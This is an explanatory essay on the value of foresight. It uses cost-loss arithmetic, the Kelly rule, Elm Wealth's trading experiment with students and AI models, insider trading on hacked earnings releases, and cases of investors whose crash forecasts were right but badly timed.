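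Suppose a disaster strikes on 10% of occasions and causes a loss of 100, and protection costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. Without a forecast, never protecting is cheaper, at an average cost of 10, than protecting every time, at a cost of 20. With a perfect forecast, the person protects only when disaster is coming, which costs 20 on one occasion in ten, or 2 on average. The perfect forecast is therefore worth 8 per occasion.

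Real forecasts miss some disasters and raise false alarms. Suppose a forecast catches 80% of disasters and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions. Over 1,000 occasions, 100 of which are disasters, it catches 80 disasters, misses 20 and raises 90 false alarms. The person pays 20 for protection 170 times, for a total of 3,400, and loses 100 in each of the 20 unprotected disasters, for a total of 2,000. The average cost is therefore 5.4 per occasion, compared with 10 if the person never buys protection, so the forecast is worth 4.6 per occasion.

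After an alarm, the chance of disaster is 80 in 170, or 47%. Protection is worth buying whenever that chance is above 20%, so the person should act on every alarm, even though more than half are false.

The result changes a great deal if protection doesn't work well. Suppose it still costs 20 but prevents only a quarter of the loss.

| Forecast | Average cost if protection prevents all of the loss | Average cost if protection prevents a quarter of the loss |
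|---|---|---|
| None (never protect) | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect | 2 | 9.5 |
| Catches 80% of disasters, with alarms on 10% of safe occasions | 5.4 | 11.4 |

In the right-hand column, a person with a perfect forecast pays 20 to save 25 once every ten occasions, and so gains an average of 0.5 per occasion. A person who acts on the imperfect forecast does worse than someone with no forecast. Both would gain much more from better protection than from better predictions. If protection prevented half of the loss instead of a quarter, the perfect forecast would be worth 3, six times as much.

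Forecasters usually report value as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) defines it. By that measure, the imperfect forecast scores 4.6 out of 8, or 0.575, when protection works fully. A score of 0 means that the forecast is no better than knowing how often disasters happen. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a study of forecasts of magnetic disturbances around the Earth, also allows for scores below 0. Negative scores are consistent with the rule that information cannot have negative value, because the score assumes a user who acts on every alarm, while Howard's ideal chooser would notice that the alarms weren't worth acting on and ignore them.

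The same forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to another, depending on what protection costs them. If the loss stays at 100 and protection works fully, the forecast helps only people whose protection costs between about 2.4 and 47. Someone who can protect themselves for 1 should always do so, because the chance of disaster is 2.4% even when there is no alarm. Protection that costs 60 is never worth buying, because the chance is only 47% even after an alarm.

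Real forecasts, too, are useful only to some people. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast of unusual warmth helped only users whose cost of preparing was between about 6% and 56% of their potential loss. An ensemble, a set of forecasts run side by side to give a probability, widened that range to between 1% and 71%. A probability helps more people because each can choose how high the risk must be before they act, as users do in the evaluation of six-hour rain forecasts in *MW-Nowcast* (2026). *GenCast* puts the cost of preparing for severe weather at typically only 1% to 20% of the loss, so people facing such weather should want to hear about even quite small chances of it.

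A forecast is most valuable when C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, equals the base rate of the event. At that point, a person without a forecast has no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting, so a forecast can improve their decision the most. Someone who already had a clear reason to choose one or the other gains less, however good the prediction.

The model assumes that the person knows which occasion the forecast is about, so it omits whatever people lose by acting too early. It also assumes that protection is all or nothing and that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. These last two assumptions matter most to someone deciding how much to risk on a prediction.

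### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb conjectured that an investor who received the news a day in advance would go bust in less than a year. The investment firm Elm Wealth tested this in November 2023 and published the results as *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). It gave $50 each to 118 young adults, more than 90% of whom were studying finance or business at selective American universities, and showed them front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication.

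Each player saw 15 front pages in random order, one for each year from 2008 to 2022. Elm Wealth chose them all from the more volatile half of trading days. It drew a third from days with employment reports, a third from days with announcements by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), and the rest at random. It blacked out anything that revealed how prices had moved. Players could bet on a rise or a fall in American shares, in 30-year government bonds, or in both. For example, a player who saw Wednesday's paper, which reported Tuesday's news, could place a bet that ran from Monday's closing price to Tuesday's.

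Players could also borrow up to 50 times their capital in each market. At that limit, they would earn 50% of their capital if the price moved 1% in their favor and lose all of it if the price moved 2% against them. They had 45 minutes, could skip any day or stop at any time, and kept what they had at the end, up to $100.

The average player finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2%, which Elm Wealth could not distinguish statistically from breaking even. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust, while 20% reached the $100 limit. Some of the players who went bust owed money by the end, and counting their debts reduces the average gain to zero.

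Anyone could have stopped at once and kept the $50, so the value of the information is how much more than $50 the players ended up with. On average it was worth $1.62 or nothing, and nearly half the players would have been better off if they had never looked. Around 1,500 people who played for fun on the firm's website did worse, with a median loss of about 30%, and 36% of them went bust.

The players guessed the direction of the market correctly on 51.5% of 2,067 trades. They were right on 56.2% of their bond trades and only 48.2% of their share trades, but they made 40% more trades in shares. Six of the website players replayed the game, which used the same 15 days for everyone, until they had memorised what prices did on each day, and then multiplied their money by 70,575. Most of the players who had only the news in advance gained next to nothing from it.

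### How much to stake

Guessing the direction was half of the problem. The players also had to choose the size of each bet, and here it helps to know the rule that John Kelly published in 1956. It is easiest to see with even-money bets, in which a player either doubles the stake or loses it. If the player is right with probability p, the Kelly rule is to stake this share of their money each time:

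f = 2p − 1

Someone who is right 60% of the time should stake 20%. Suppose this person starts with $100 and makes ten bets, winning six and losing four, as expected. The order of the wins and losses doesn't affect the result.

| Share staked each time | Money after six wins and four losses | Average over all possible runs of ten bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $116 | $122 |
| 20% | $122 | $148 |
| 40% | $98 | $216 |
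| 50% | $71 | $259 |
| 100% | $0 | $619 |

Every row uses the same predictions with different stakes. A bettor who stakes half each time is right more often than not but loses money, because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain. Large stakes are tempting because the average, shown in the right-hand column, keeps rising with the stake. But more and more of that average comes from a few very lucky runs. Someone who stakes everything each time has a 0.6% chance of finishing with $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing. Betting by the Kelly rule gives a lower average than these larger stakes but the fastest growth over a long series of bets.

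It also depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the bettor in the table believed they were right 70% of the time, ten points too high. Following the rule, they would stake 40% and end with $98, losing everything they had gained by being right.

In financial markets, the equivalent rule sets the size of a position, as a multiple of capital, by dividing the expected return per unit of risk by the size of a typical daily move. Elm Wealth assumed that players expected to be right 55% of the time, which gives an expected return of about 0.1 per unit of risk. With typical daily moves of 1.75% in shares and 1.25% in bonds, they should have taken positions of about six times their capital in shares and eight times in bonds.

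Many players went far beyond this. Players held positions of more than 20 times their capital on about 30% of the days they traded. A player used the full limit in both markets at once on 17 occasions, each with close to a 50% chance of losing everything that day. Players also did not bet more when they were more likely to be right. Correct bets outnumbered wrong ones by two to one on eight of the 30 chances to trade, but the players as a group staked no more on those eight.

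### Bad reading or bad sizing?

Elm Wealth's figures support a more even split between bet sizing and prediction than its own account, which puts most of the emphasis on sizing. If the players had made the same guesses but always bet six times their capital on shares and eight times on bonds, none of them would have gone bust. Only 4% would have lost more than half their money, compared with about 28% in the actual game. But their average gain would have risen only from 3.2% to 10%. Better sizing could not have made many of them rich, because they had little idea which way the market would go.

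Better reading of the front page would have earned much more. Elm Wealth also tested a few simple rules, such as betting against bonds when most of the front page pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation. The rules were right 58% of the time for shares and 64% for bonds. With stakes held at the same sensible level, they would have earned a player 140%, compared with 10% at a success rate of 51.5%. The 140% figure is probably too high, because the firm may well have chosen the rules already knowing how the markets had moved, and one of them, which counts higher energy prices as good for shares, is not what most people would have guessed.

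Five veteran traders also took the test, including the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of a leading hedge fund. They were right about 63% of the time, and all five made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. They placed no bet on about a third of their chances and bet heavily on others, which Elm Wealth considers the main reason for their success. But skipping the unclear days takes skill in reading the news as well as in sizing bets, because a trader has to recognize which headlines they understand.

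The veterans were a very small group of five, and they played without supervision. One of them multiplied their money by 5.6, which accounts for roughly 70% of the group's total gain. The students could at most double their money. With the same limit, the veterans' average gain would have been nearer 60%, still far above the students'.

The experiment has other weaknesses. All the players bet on the same 15 days and 30 price movements, so a different set of front pages could have given quite different success rates. The $50 was a gift, so students had good reason to gamble for the $100 because they could lose none of their own money. Elm Wealth acknowledges that people would treat their life savings differently. It also manages investments, and its founder co-wrote a book on how much to stake, so the finding that sizing matters most suits its business. These weaknesses don't explain away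 the players who went bust, but they are a reason not to apply the 16% figure to anyone outside the game.

Elm Wealth also applied Howard's question to its crystal ball. It estimated that seeing all 15 front pages would be worth at most 21% of an investor's wealth if the investor was right 60% of the time and bet sensible amounts, but the pages are worth nothing to someone who is right half the time.

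### AI models play the same game

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (June 2026), Bell, Haghani and White repeated the test for Elm Wealth with four AI models: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They gave each model the text of the front pages and an imaginary $1 million to start with, and instructed it to play ten rounds as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake.

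The researchers then gave the game to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with stronger reasoning. Finally, they told the models to read Elm Wealth's book, *The Missing Billionaires*, before playing. In the table, "swing" is the standard deviation of the daily return, a measure of how much of its money a model put at risk.

| Model | Standard version | Stronger reasoning | After the book |
|---|---|---|---|
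| Claude | 60.7% right, swing 33.3%, ended with $2.59m | 67.9% right, swing 19.5%, ended with $3.34m | 65.3% right, swing 4.8%, ended with $1.37m |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% right, swing 19.4%, ended with $1.47m | 62.6% right, swing 27.0%, ended with $2.76m | 61.5% right, swing 4.1%, ended with $1.20m |
| Grok | 48.8% right, swing 34.8%, ended with $0.97m | Not available | 46.8% right, swing 6.3%, ended with $1.12m (standard version) |
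| Gemini | 42.3% right, swing 38.5%, ended with $0.49m | 55.3% right, swing 53.3%, ended with $0.53m | 57.9% right, swing 9.9%, ended with $1.30m |

Gemini is the clearest case of good predictions going to waste. With stronger reasoning, its success rate rose by 13 percentage points, but it also took larger positions and still lost almost half its money. A rule of thumb explains how. The rate at which money compounds is roughly the average return minus half the variance, where the variance is the square of the swing. For Gemini this gives

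0.083 − 0.533² / 2 ≈ −0.06

Before Gemini read the book, it made an average of 8.3% a day, but its returns swung so widely that its money was on course to shrink by about 6% a day once gains and losses compounded. At that rate, a typical player would have about 40% of the original money left after fifteen days. After reading the book, Gemini was right about as often as before, but its returns swung only a fifth as much, and it finished 30% ahead.

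Bell, Haghani and White conclude that all the AIs took far too much risk. They use the Merton share, a relative of the Kelly rule, which sets the ideal swing by dividing the return per unit of risk by a number for how much the investor dislikes risk. They put that number between 2 and 4 for a typical wealthy investor. The Kelly rule is the special case in which it is 1. By this measure, their conclusion fits the standard models but not the stronger version of Claude, which earned 0.50 per unit of risk. Its ideal swing was between 12.5% and 25%, and its actual swing was 19.5%. ChatGPT and Gemini did overbet, and Gemini did so enormously.

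After Claude read the book, its swing fell to 4.8%, well under half of what the formula recommends, and its final wealth dropped from $3.34 million to $1.37 million. The researchers accept that Claude and ChatGPT may have become too cautious. All four models had already learned the Kelly rule and applied it well to a game of biased coin flips, but their standard versions did not apply it to shares and bonds. A person who has learned how to size a bet may likewise fail to recognise when to use that knowledge.

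The success rates are less certain than the effect of the book. The front pages dated from 2008 to 2022, and the models' training text describes what markets did in those years, so they may have remembered some of the answers. The researchers told the models to use only general reasoning and monitored that reasoning for every model except Grok, but a memory could influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning. Ten rounds are also much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because a model tended to make similar bets every time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

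How much to stake on a prediction is becoming a practical question for people who invest through AI. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that the Munich bank Scalable Capital now lets customers place trades through AI assistants, though customers must approve each trade.

### A real crystal ball, stolen

Companies send their earnings announcements to newswire firms several hours before publication. Between 2010 and 2015, according to *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019), hackers broke into the three largest of these firms and passed the announcements to traders, who could then buy or sell knowing what the news would be. The traders sometimes had to act quickly. In one case, the SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that they had 36 minutes between when a company submitted bad news and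 when it was released.

Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, used trading records to study how well people who had read earnings announcements in advance chose which ones to trade on. They traded on 1,029 announcements, only 9.25% of those they could have used, according to a draft of the study quoted by Levine (2019) in *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful*. About 31% of their trades were in the tenth of shares that rose most or the tenth that fell most, compared with about 20% if they had picked at random. The shares they traded moved by 5.15% on average, compared with 11.3% for the biggest movers. Xie concludes that even someone who has read an earnings announcement in advance will often misjudge how the market will respond.

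That may be too harsh a judgement of the traders. They preferred shares that were easy to buy and sell in quantity, and large trades in obscure companies might have moved the price or attracted attention. They may have recognised some of the winners and chosen not to trade them. Xie allowed for how easily each share traded, but could not observe how much the traders feared being caught.

They made more than $100 million, so the title of Levine's column understates their success. The SEC alleged that some of them were right 77% of the time, compared with an average of about 63% for the veterans in the Crystal Ball Challenge. They had a more specific prediction than the veterans did, since a company's earnings bear directly on its own share price, and they could ignore nine out of ten announcements. In Xie's data, they were 40% more likely to trade when a company's earnings and revenue surprised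 analysts in the same direction, and they traded less when analysts disagreed with one another. They also read the text of each announcement and avoided companies where it conflicted with the figures, according to the Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto.

Trading on the information also made it less valuable. Akey and colleagues found that the hackers' trading brought 15% more of the earnings news into share prices before publication, and that the dealers on the other side responded by charging more to trade. As the bets grew, each extra dollar could earn less. Prosecutors and regulators eventually charged more than 20 people, and those outside Ukraine pleaded guilty or were convicted. A full estimate of what the foresight was worth to them would also have to account for time in prison.

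### From bets to disasters

All this evidence is about money, and some of it probably makes foresight look less useful than it would be against a disaster. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a share can fall on good news if they had hoped for better. A trader with tomorrow's paper therefore has to judge both the news and how much of it investors already expected. A flood, by contrast, rises just as high when everyone expects it, and someone who knows it is coming knows to move their belongings to higher ground.

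In other respects, the game was much easier than facing a disaster. The players knew the exact day, could act at the press of a button, paid nothing to trade, and did not have to persuade anyone. Of the six steps from a true prediction to safety, the game tested little besides choosing the right action and doing it in the right amount. Players could also bet again the next day, whereas a household that loses its home may not get another chance to use what it has learned.

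This also affects the cost-loss model, which ranks decisions by their average cost. Suppose a family with no income faces a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would take 95% of its savings, and protection costs 5% of its savings a year. The average loss is only 1.9% a year, so by the cost-loss rule the family should go without protection. By the Kelly rule, which is based on how wealth grows over time, it should buy protection. In fifty years the family can expect one disaster, which would leave it with 5% of its savings. If it pays for protection every year instead, it keeps about 7.7%. Protection is therefore the better choice, although it costs more than twice the average loss.

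The rule also applies to people who stake too much. A seer who sells their house and quits their job over a prediction they are 60% sure of is close to the bottom row of the betting table, and a single error could ruin them. They would usually do better to stake less at first, by keeping some money within reach, storing some water, or finding out where they could stay, and do more as the evidence improves.

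The Kelly rule cannot settle how much anyone should pay to avoid being killed. The rule scores an outcome by the logarithm of the wealth that remains, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If death counts as zero wealth, a person should give up almost everything they own to remove even the smallest chance of dying. But people routinely accept small risks of death for minor benefits, as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

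## What goes wrong when the date is missing?

The players in Elm Wealth's game always knew which day a front page described. People who foresee an earthquake or a market crash usually know much less. They may have good reasons to think it will come but almost no idea when.

It is easier to know that something will happen than to know when, partly because a forecast without a date can come true at any time, so it is at least as likely to be right as one that names a date. It can also rest on fewer facts. An investor who sees that share prices are far too high for what companies earn can conclude that they will fall. To say when, the investor would also have to know what will set off the fall. Tony Dye, a British fund manager who spent years warning of a crash, pointed out in Coggan's *Tony Dye* (2005) that people did not know what had caused the 1987 crash even after it happened.

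In *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded the investment firm GMO, put the chance that the bubble in AI shares will never burst at "slim to none". In Kiplinger's *Investor Jeremy Grantham on AI Stocks, Long-Term Opportunities*, he guessed that it would burst anytime from the next Wednesday to a couple of years away. A year without a crash could not prove the undated forecast wrong, so the forecast is safer to make, but it is also harder to use.

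### A certain disaster that keeps not coming

Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of striking each year. The chance of escaping it for ever is zero, but the chance of escaping it for n years is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten years, 36% for twenty and 8% for fifty. Someone who correctly predicts the disaster without giving a date will therefore probably look wrong for at least the first ten years.

Now suppose the disaster would cost 100, and a precaution prevents the whole loss but must be bought every year. By the cost-loss rule, it is worth buying at any price below 5 a year. At 3 a year, the seer will pay for twenty years on average, or 60 in total. A seer who knew the date would pay only 3, by buying the precaution just for the year of the disaster.

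About 18% of seers will still be waiting after 33 years. By then they will have spent 99, almost as much as the disaster would have cost them. They should pay again in the thirty-fourth year, because the money they have spent is gone either way and another 3 buys protection worth 5.

A missing date matters more when protection is expensive. If protection costs 20 a year, perhaps because the family has to live somewhere else, it isn't worth buying to save an average of 5 a year. The family stays at home and eventually loses 100. If they knew the year, they would pay 20 once and save 80. An undated prediction rules out many drastic responses, such as evacuation, however certain the disaster is. The one-in-three chance over fifty years that Rita McGrath gives for a Cascadia earthquake is about 0.8% a year. That would justify spending up to 0.8% of the avoidable loss each year, which might pay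 for stored water but not for a second home.

Real people who foresee a catastrophe also have doubts, which should grow with each year that passes without it. For example, someone might start out thinking there is an 80% chance that the 5% danger is real and a 20% chance that there is no danger.

| Quiet years so far | Confidence that the danger is real | Chance of disaster in the next year |
|---|---|---|
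| 0 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 71% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 59% | 2.9% |

After twenty years without the catastrophe, a precaution that costs 3 is no longer worth buying. If the danger was real all along, this person is now unprotected despite having reasoned correctly at every stage. A neighbour who was only 50% sure at the start would never have bought the precaution.

### Right about the crash, and poorer

Betting on a disaster without knowing when it will happen can be worse than waiting for it. An investor who expects a stock index to fall can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. The investor profits if the price has fallen by then. Suppose the investor sells short at 100, the index rises by 20% a year, and then it halves. The table leaves out fees, dividends and interest.

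| Years before the crash | Index at its peak | Seller's loss at the peak | Index after it halves | Seller's final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 60 | Gains 40 |
| 2 | 144 | 44 | 72 | Gains 28 |
| 3 | 172.8 | 72.8 | 86.4 | Gains 13.6 |
| 4 | 207.4 | 107.4 | 103.7 | Loses 3.7 |
| 5 | 248.8 | 148.8 | 124.4 | Loses 24.4 |

If the crash takes longer than about three years and ten months, the seller loses even though half the value of the index disappears, as predicted. If it comes sooner, the seller still has to survive until then, because a broker will demand more cash as the price rises. A seller with 50 to spare has to give up when the index reaches 150, during the third year, and loses all of it. When the index falls to 86.4, that seller is no longer in the market. (Selling half as much would have let the same 50 last until the index reached 200, so this is partly a problem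 of sizing.)

Someone who sells their own shares and keeps the cash cannot be forced out. But if the crash comes after four years, they still have 100, while a neighbour who ignored the warning and kept their shares through the crash has 103.7.

### Other people's patience

Even a trader who knows what will happen, and by what date, may lose money because of what prices do in between. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds on the same future day. One sells for 240,000 Deutschmarks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and holds both contracts until delivery is certain to make 5,000, because the prices must meet by then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands 5,000 immediately, and a trader who does not have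 the money must close the position at a loss.

Most such traders invest other people's money, which makes their position weaker. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples, an asset is worth 1 and the traders know it, but pessimistic sellers have pushed its price down to 0.90. The traders invest everything they have. Then the sellers become more pessimistic and the price falls to 0.76. Anyone who buys now will earn 31% when the price recovers, compared with 11% at 0.90. But the clients see only a loss and withdraw some of their money, so the traders have to sell part of their holdings when they would most like to buy.

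The clients are being reasonable, because they cannot judge the strategy for themselves and a manager who is early produces the same results as one who is wrong.

Something similar happened to Dye, the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, which managed more than £60 billion at its peak, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). In 1995, when the FTSE 100 index of large London-listed companies was approaching 4,000, he began to warn that shares were too expensive, and from 1996 he moved large sums of clients' money into cash. Shares kept rising. By 1999 the firm ranked 66th out of 67 for performance and was losing clients quickly. His clients had missed an estimated £8.5 billion in gains, according to the Telegraph's obituary, quoted in the blog post *Tony Dye RIP*.

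Dye left early in 2000, and told Coggan that it was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out". Within about a month, technology shares began to collapse. In July, Cope (2000) reported in *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table* that the firm had risen from 63rd to first in a single quarter. It had kept to Dye's general approach and still thought most technology shares overvalued. His foresight helped his former employer and the clients who had stayed, but he had already lost his job because of it.

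One good quarter did not make up for the years before it. The firm still ranked 63rd over twelve months and 56th over five years. The FTSE stood at 6,400 in March 2000, so even a fall by half would leave it only 20% below its level at Dye's first warning. A client who sold in 1995 would have had to wait until about 2003 to buy back at that lower price, earning interest on cash instead of dividends for eight years.

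Dye also forecast in 2002 that British house prices would fall by at least 30%, which had not happened when he died in March 2008. In 2005 he again thought a crash was imminent. Someone who predicts crashes often enough will sometimes be right, so his story is better evidence of how long clients will wait than of how well he could forecast.

On 30 March 2000, Julian Robertson announced in New York that he was closing all six of his Tiger funds (Karchmer, 2000, *Tiger Management closes*). He had refused to chase technology shares, and Tiger's assets had fallen from about $20 billion to $6.5 billion in two years. In a letter to investors, he blamed an irrational market and their withdrawals, and saw "no real indication that a quick end is in sight". The Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies list their shares, had peaked that same month. The boom was only part of Robertson's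 trouble, since Tiger had also lost $2 billion on a bet against the Japanese yen.

Grantham's firm lost many clients in those years but survived. In *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market*, Van Sickle asked whether the firm would have gone bust if the bubble had lasted another year, and Grantham said he thought so. He told Kiplinger that clients start to fire a sceptical manager after about eighteen months, while a bubble can take two to four years to burst. People who invest their own money have an advantage because they depend only on their own patience.

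### Staying too long

Informed investors have reasons besides impatient clients for not betting against a bubble. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a market in which these investors together have enough money to end the bubble but choose to profit from it instead.

In the model, share prices rise quickly for good reasons until, at some unknown moment, they pass what the companies are worth. Professional investors notice this one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size. Anyone who sells immediately gives up further gains, but anyone still holding shares in the crash loses everything the bubble had added. The best time to sell is just before the others do, so each investor waits for a while after noticing. If they notice far enough apart, too few sell to burst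 the bubble before it reaches its maximum size, even though they all know about it.

In such a market, better research may not reveal the date of a crash, because the date can depend on when investors expect one another to sell. Announcing the date could also change it. If everyone learned that the crash would come on 1 June, they would try to sell on 31 May.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the shares that 53 hedge fund managers held from 1998 to 2000. When the Nasdaq peaked, these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in highly priced technology companies, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. They tended to sell each company's shares before the price collapsed and switch to others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. The managers did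 not need to know the date of the general crash, because they made many smaller judgements about individual companies. But the evidence comes from a single bubble, and Brunnermeier and Nagel present it as a description rather than a test of the theory.

A correct forecast with no date is hardest to keep believing when other people have been getting rich by ignoring it. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for George Soros, called the end of the internet bubble in spring 1999, when prices still had a long way to rise. Yet his fund was heavily exposed when they fell in 2000, and he resigned that April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he explained. Isaac Newton sold his South Sea Company shares in 1720 for £7,000, a profit of £3,500, but later bought back in and lost £20,000.

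Outside the markets, people are often too late because they wait for certainty. Whether they can wait safely depends on the lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm. Suppose a town needs three years to build a flood wall, and unmistakable signs of a flood appear only one year ahead. If the town waits for the signs, the wall will be two years late. If the chance of a flood is 5% each year, a town that starts building today has a 14% chance of being flooded before it finishes. If it first spends five years studying the question, the chance is 34%.

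### Visionaries who did not get rich

In technology, the gap between too early and too late can be very small. Brand's 1988 book *The Media Lab* describes an MIT laboratory whose founder, Nicholas Negroponte, expected every communications technology to be redefined. About three decades later, in *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern judged the book's forecasts "remarkably accurate". But few of the people in the book got rich from those forecasts, because they acted a few years too early or too late and somebody else made the fortune.

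Gwern's explanation begins with bottlenecks. An invention becomes practical only when all its parts do, and people can foresee it without knowing which part will hold it up. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, but according to Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, the sensors, displays and batteries stayed too expensive for decades. Experts can also misjudge which part is the bottleneck. In a 1969 poll, 35 of 42 AI researchers expected machines to match human intelligence in ten to a hundred years, and the field broadly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern estimates that computers of the time were at least a million times too weak.

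An entrepreneur who launches before the parts are ready goes bankrupt, and one who waits until they are obviously ready will find that somebody else has taken the market, because many people have the same idea and some are always trying it. Investors cannot easily avoid this problem by betting on the technology as a whole. Of the 272 car companies in 1909, three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. Someone who knew in 2000 that a social network would make its founder at least $10 billion by 2010 could not have bought shares in Facebook, which did not exist yet and then stayed private for years.

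Gwern admits that survivorship and hindsight bias distort how people remember successful companies, but the same biases affect his own evidence. He already knew about smartphones when he judged the book, and a vague forecast is easy to read as correct once the outcome is known. He gives many striking cases but does not count the book's successful and failed predictions. A fair test would involve listing all the predictions, deciding in advance what counts as success, and comparing the forecasters' fortunes with those of similar people who had foreseen nothing.

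That comparison matters because fortunes are rare. Suppose that one engineer in 10,000 makes a fortune, and that correctly foreseeing a technology makes this twenty times more likely. A book about 100 engineers with that foresight would still have an 82% chance of including nobody who made a fortune. Many people at a university laboratory were also presumably not trying to make a fortune.

Gwern also quotes a remark that weakens his argument. Palmer Luckey, who sold his virtual reality company Oculus to Facebook in 2014, said that someone could have built the Oculus headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. If Luckey is right, the opportunity was open for years, and an approximate date would have been enough.

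Gwern argues more convincingly that forecasts can help society even if they do not help the forecaster. He compares society to a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts. One good strategy is to play each machine in proportion to its chance of being the best, so the gambler returns less and less often to machines that have paid badly but never abandons them completely. Entrepreneurs who keep reviving failed ideas do something similar. Most lose, but when one succeeds, customers receive most of the benefit. A forecast can also help a government agency decide which bottleneck to work on.

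Undated disasters are also easier for large groups to handle because the yearly total is fairly predictable. An insurer that covers 1,000 towns, each with an independent 5% annual chance of disaster, can expect about 50 disasters a year, and usually between 36 and 64, so it can set its prices without knowing when any particular town will be hit. This does not work for a market crash or a pandemic, which would strike most of its customers at once.

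### Acting without a date

The best precautions against an undated disaster are those that last. A flood wall that needs little upkeep protects the town whenever the flood comes. If the town has a 5% chance each year of losing 100, and the interest rate is 3%, such a wall is worth building if it costs no more than 62.5. Precautions that have to be renewed must be much cheaper, as in the earlier example.

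When full protection costs too much, people can sometimes pay a little to be able to act later. Investors do this with put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price for a limited time. Suppose a sceptic pays 3 a year for the right to sell 100 worth of shares for 90. In the year that shares halve, the right is worth 40. If that happens in the fifth year, the sceptic has paid 15 in total and makes a net gain of 25, without ever owing more than 3 in a year. The short seller would have lost money over the same period. But options can also be too expensive. At these prices, buying them is profitable on average only if the chance of such a crash is above 7.5% a year, and sellers charge more when many people are afraid.

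Keeping money in reserve has a similar effect. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, traders do best to hold back some cash if the chance that prices will get worse before they recover is above 35%. Some funds also bar clients from withdrawing for one to three years, though clients dislike this because it can trap them with a bad manager. For inventions, Gwern suggests building prototypes. Charles Babbage failed to produce a practical mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but a small working model might have let others build a full version sooner, once faster components existed.

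People can also decide in advance what would make them act. Grantham began to sell American shares at the end of 1997, when prices reached 21 times earnings, their level at the 1929 peak. This threshold gave him a reason to start that did not depend on his mood or his clients', but he could not tell from it when the crash would come, and prices went on to reach 35 times earnings. For a physical danger, the trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If a town needs three years to build a wall, a sign that appears one year before the flood comes too late.

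Someone who predicts a catastrophe also needs a rule for reconsidering, since the prediction may be wrong. After a poor year in 2004, Dye introduced two such rules at his new firm. The firm would formally review any share that moved more than 20% against its position, relative to the market, and any position that had not performed within six months. It is uncertain whether such rules improve results, because they are the habits of individual investors, and nobody has compared those investors with similar ones who had no rules. Dye's rules required a review rather than a sale. A rule that made him abandon any position after six disappointing months would have put his clients back into shares by 1997, three years before the crash.

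## Why are true warnings so often not acted on?

A client who heard Tony Dye's warnings in 1996 could not easily tell them apart from those of other pessimists in the City of London. True and false warnings look much alike when they arrive, so recipients have to judge them partly by how often such warnings turn out to be right.

They may seldom be right, even when the forecasters are good at their job. Suppose that 1 possible danger in 1,000 is real, and that forecasters give a warning for 90% of the real dangers and only 1% of the unreal ones. Out of 100,000 possible dangers, the results would be:

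| | Real dangers | Unreal dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No warning | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 1,089 warnings, 90 are correct, or about 8%. The forecasters raise the alarm over only a small share of unreal dangers, but there are so many of these that false alarms outnumber correct warnings by eleven to one. Someone who assumes that every warning is false will be right about 92% of the time.

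If forecasters caught every real danger, the chance that a danger they warn about is real would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% of unreal dangers to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A second warning from equally good forecasters who make their mistakes independently would raise it from 8% to 89%. If the second group only repeated what it heard from the first, the chance would stay at 8%, and the person warned often can't tell whether the two warnings are independent.

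### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Someone who doubts a warning may still have good reason to act on it. In this example, the warning raises the estimated chance of danger from 0.1% to 8%, so by the cost-loss rule, any precaution that costs less than 8% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking.

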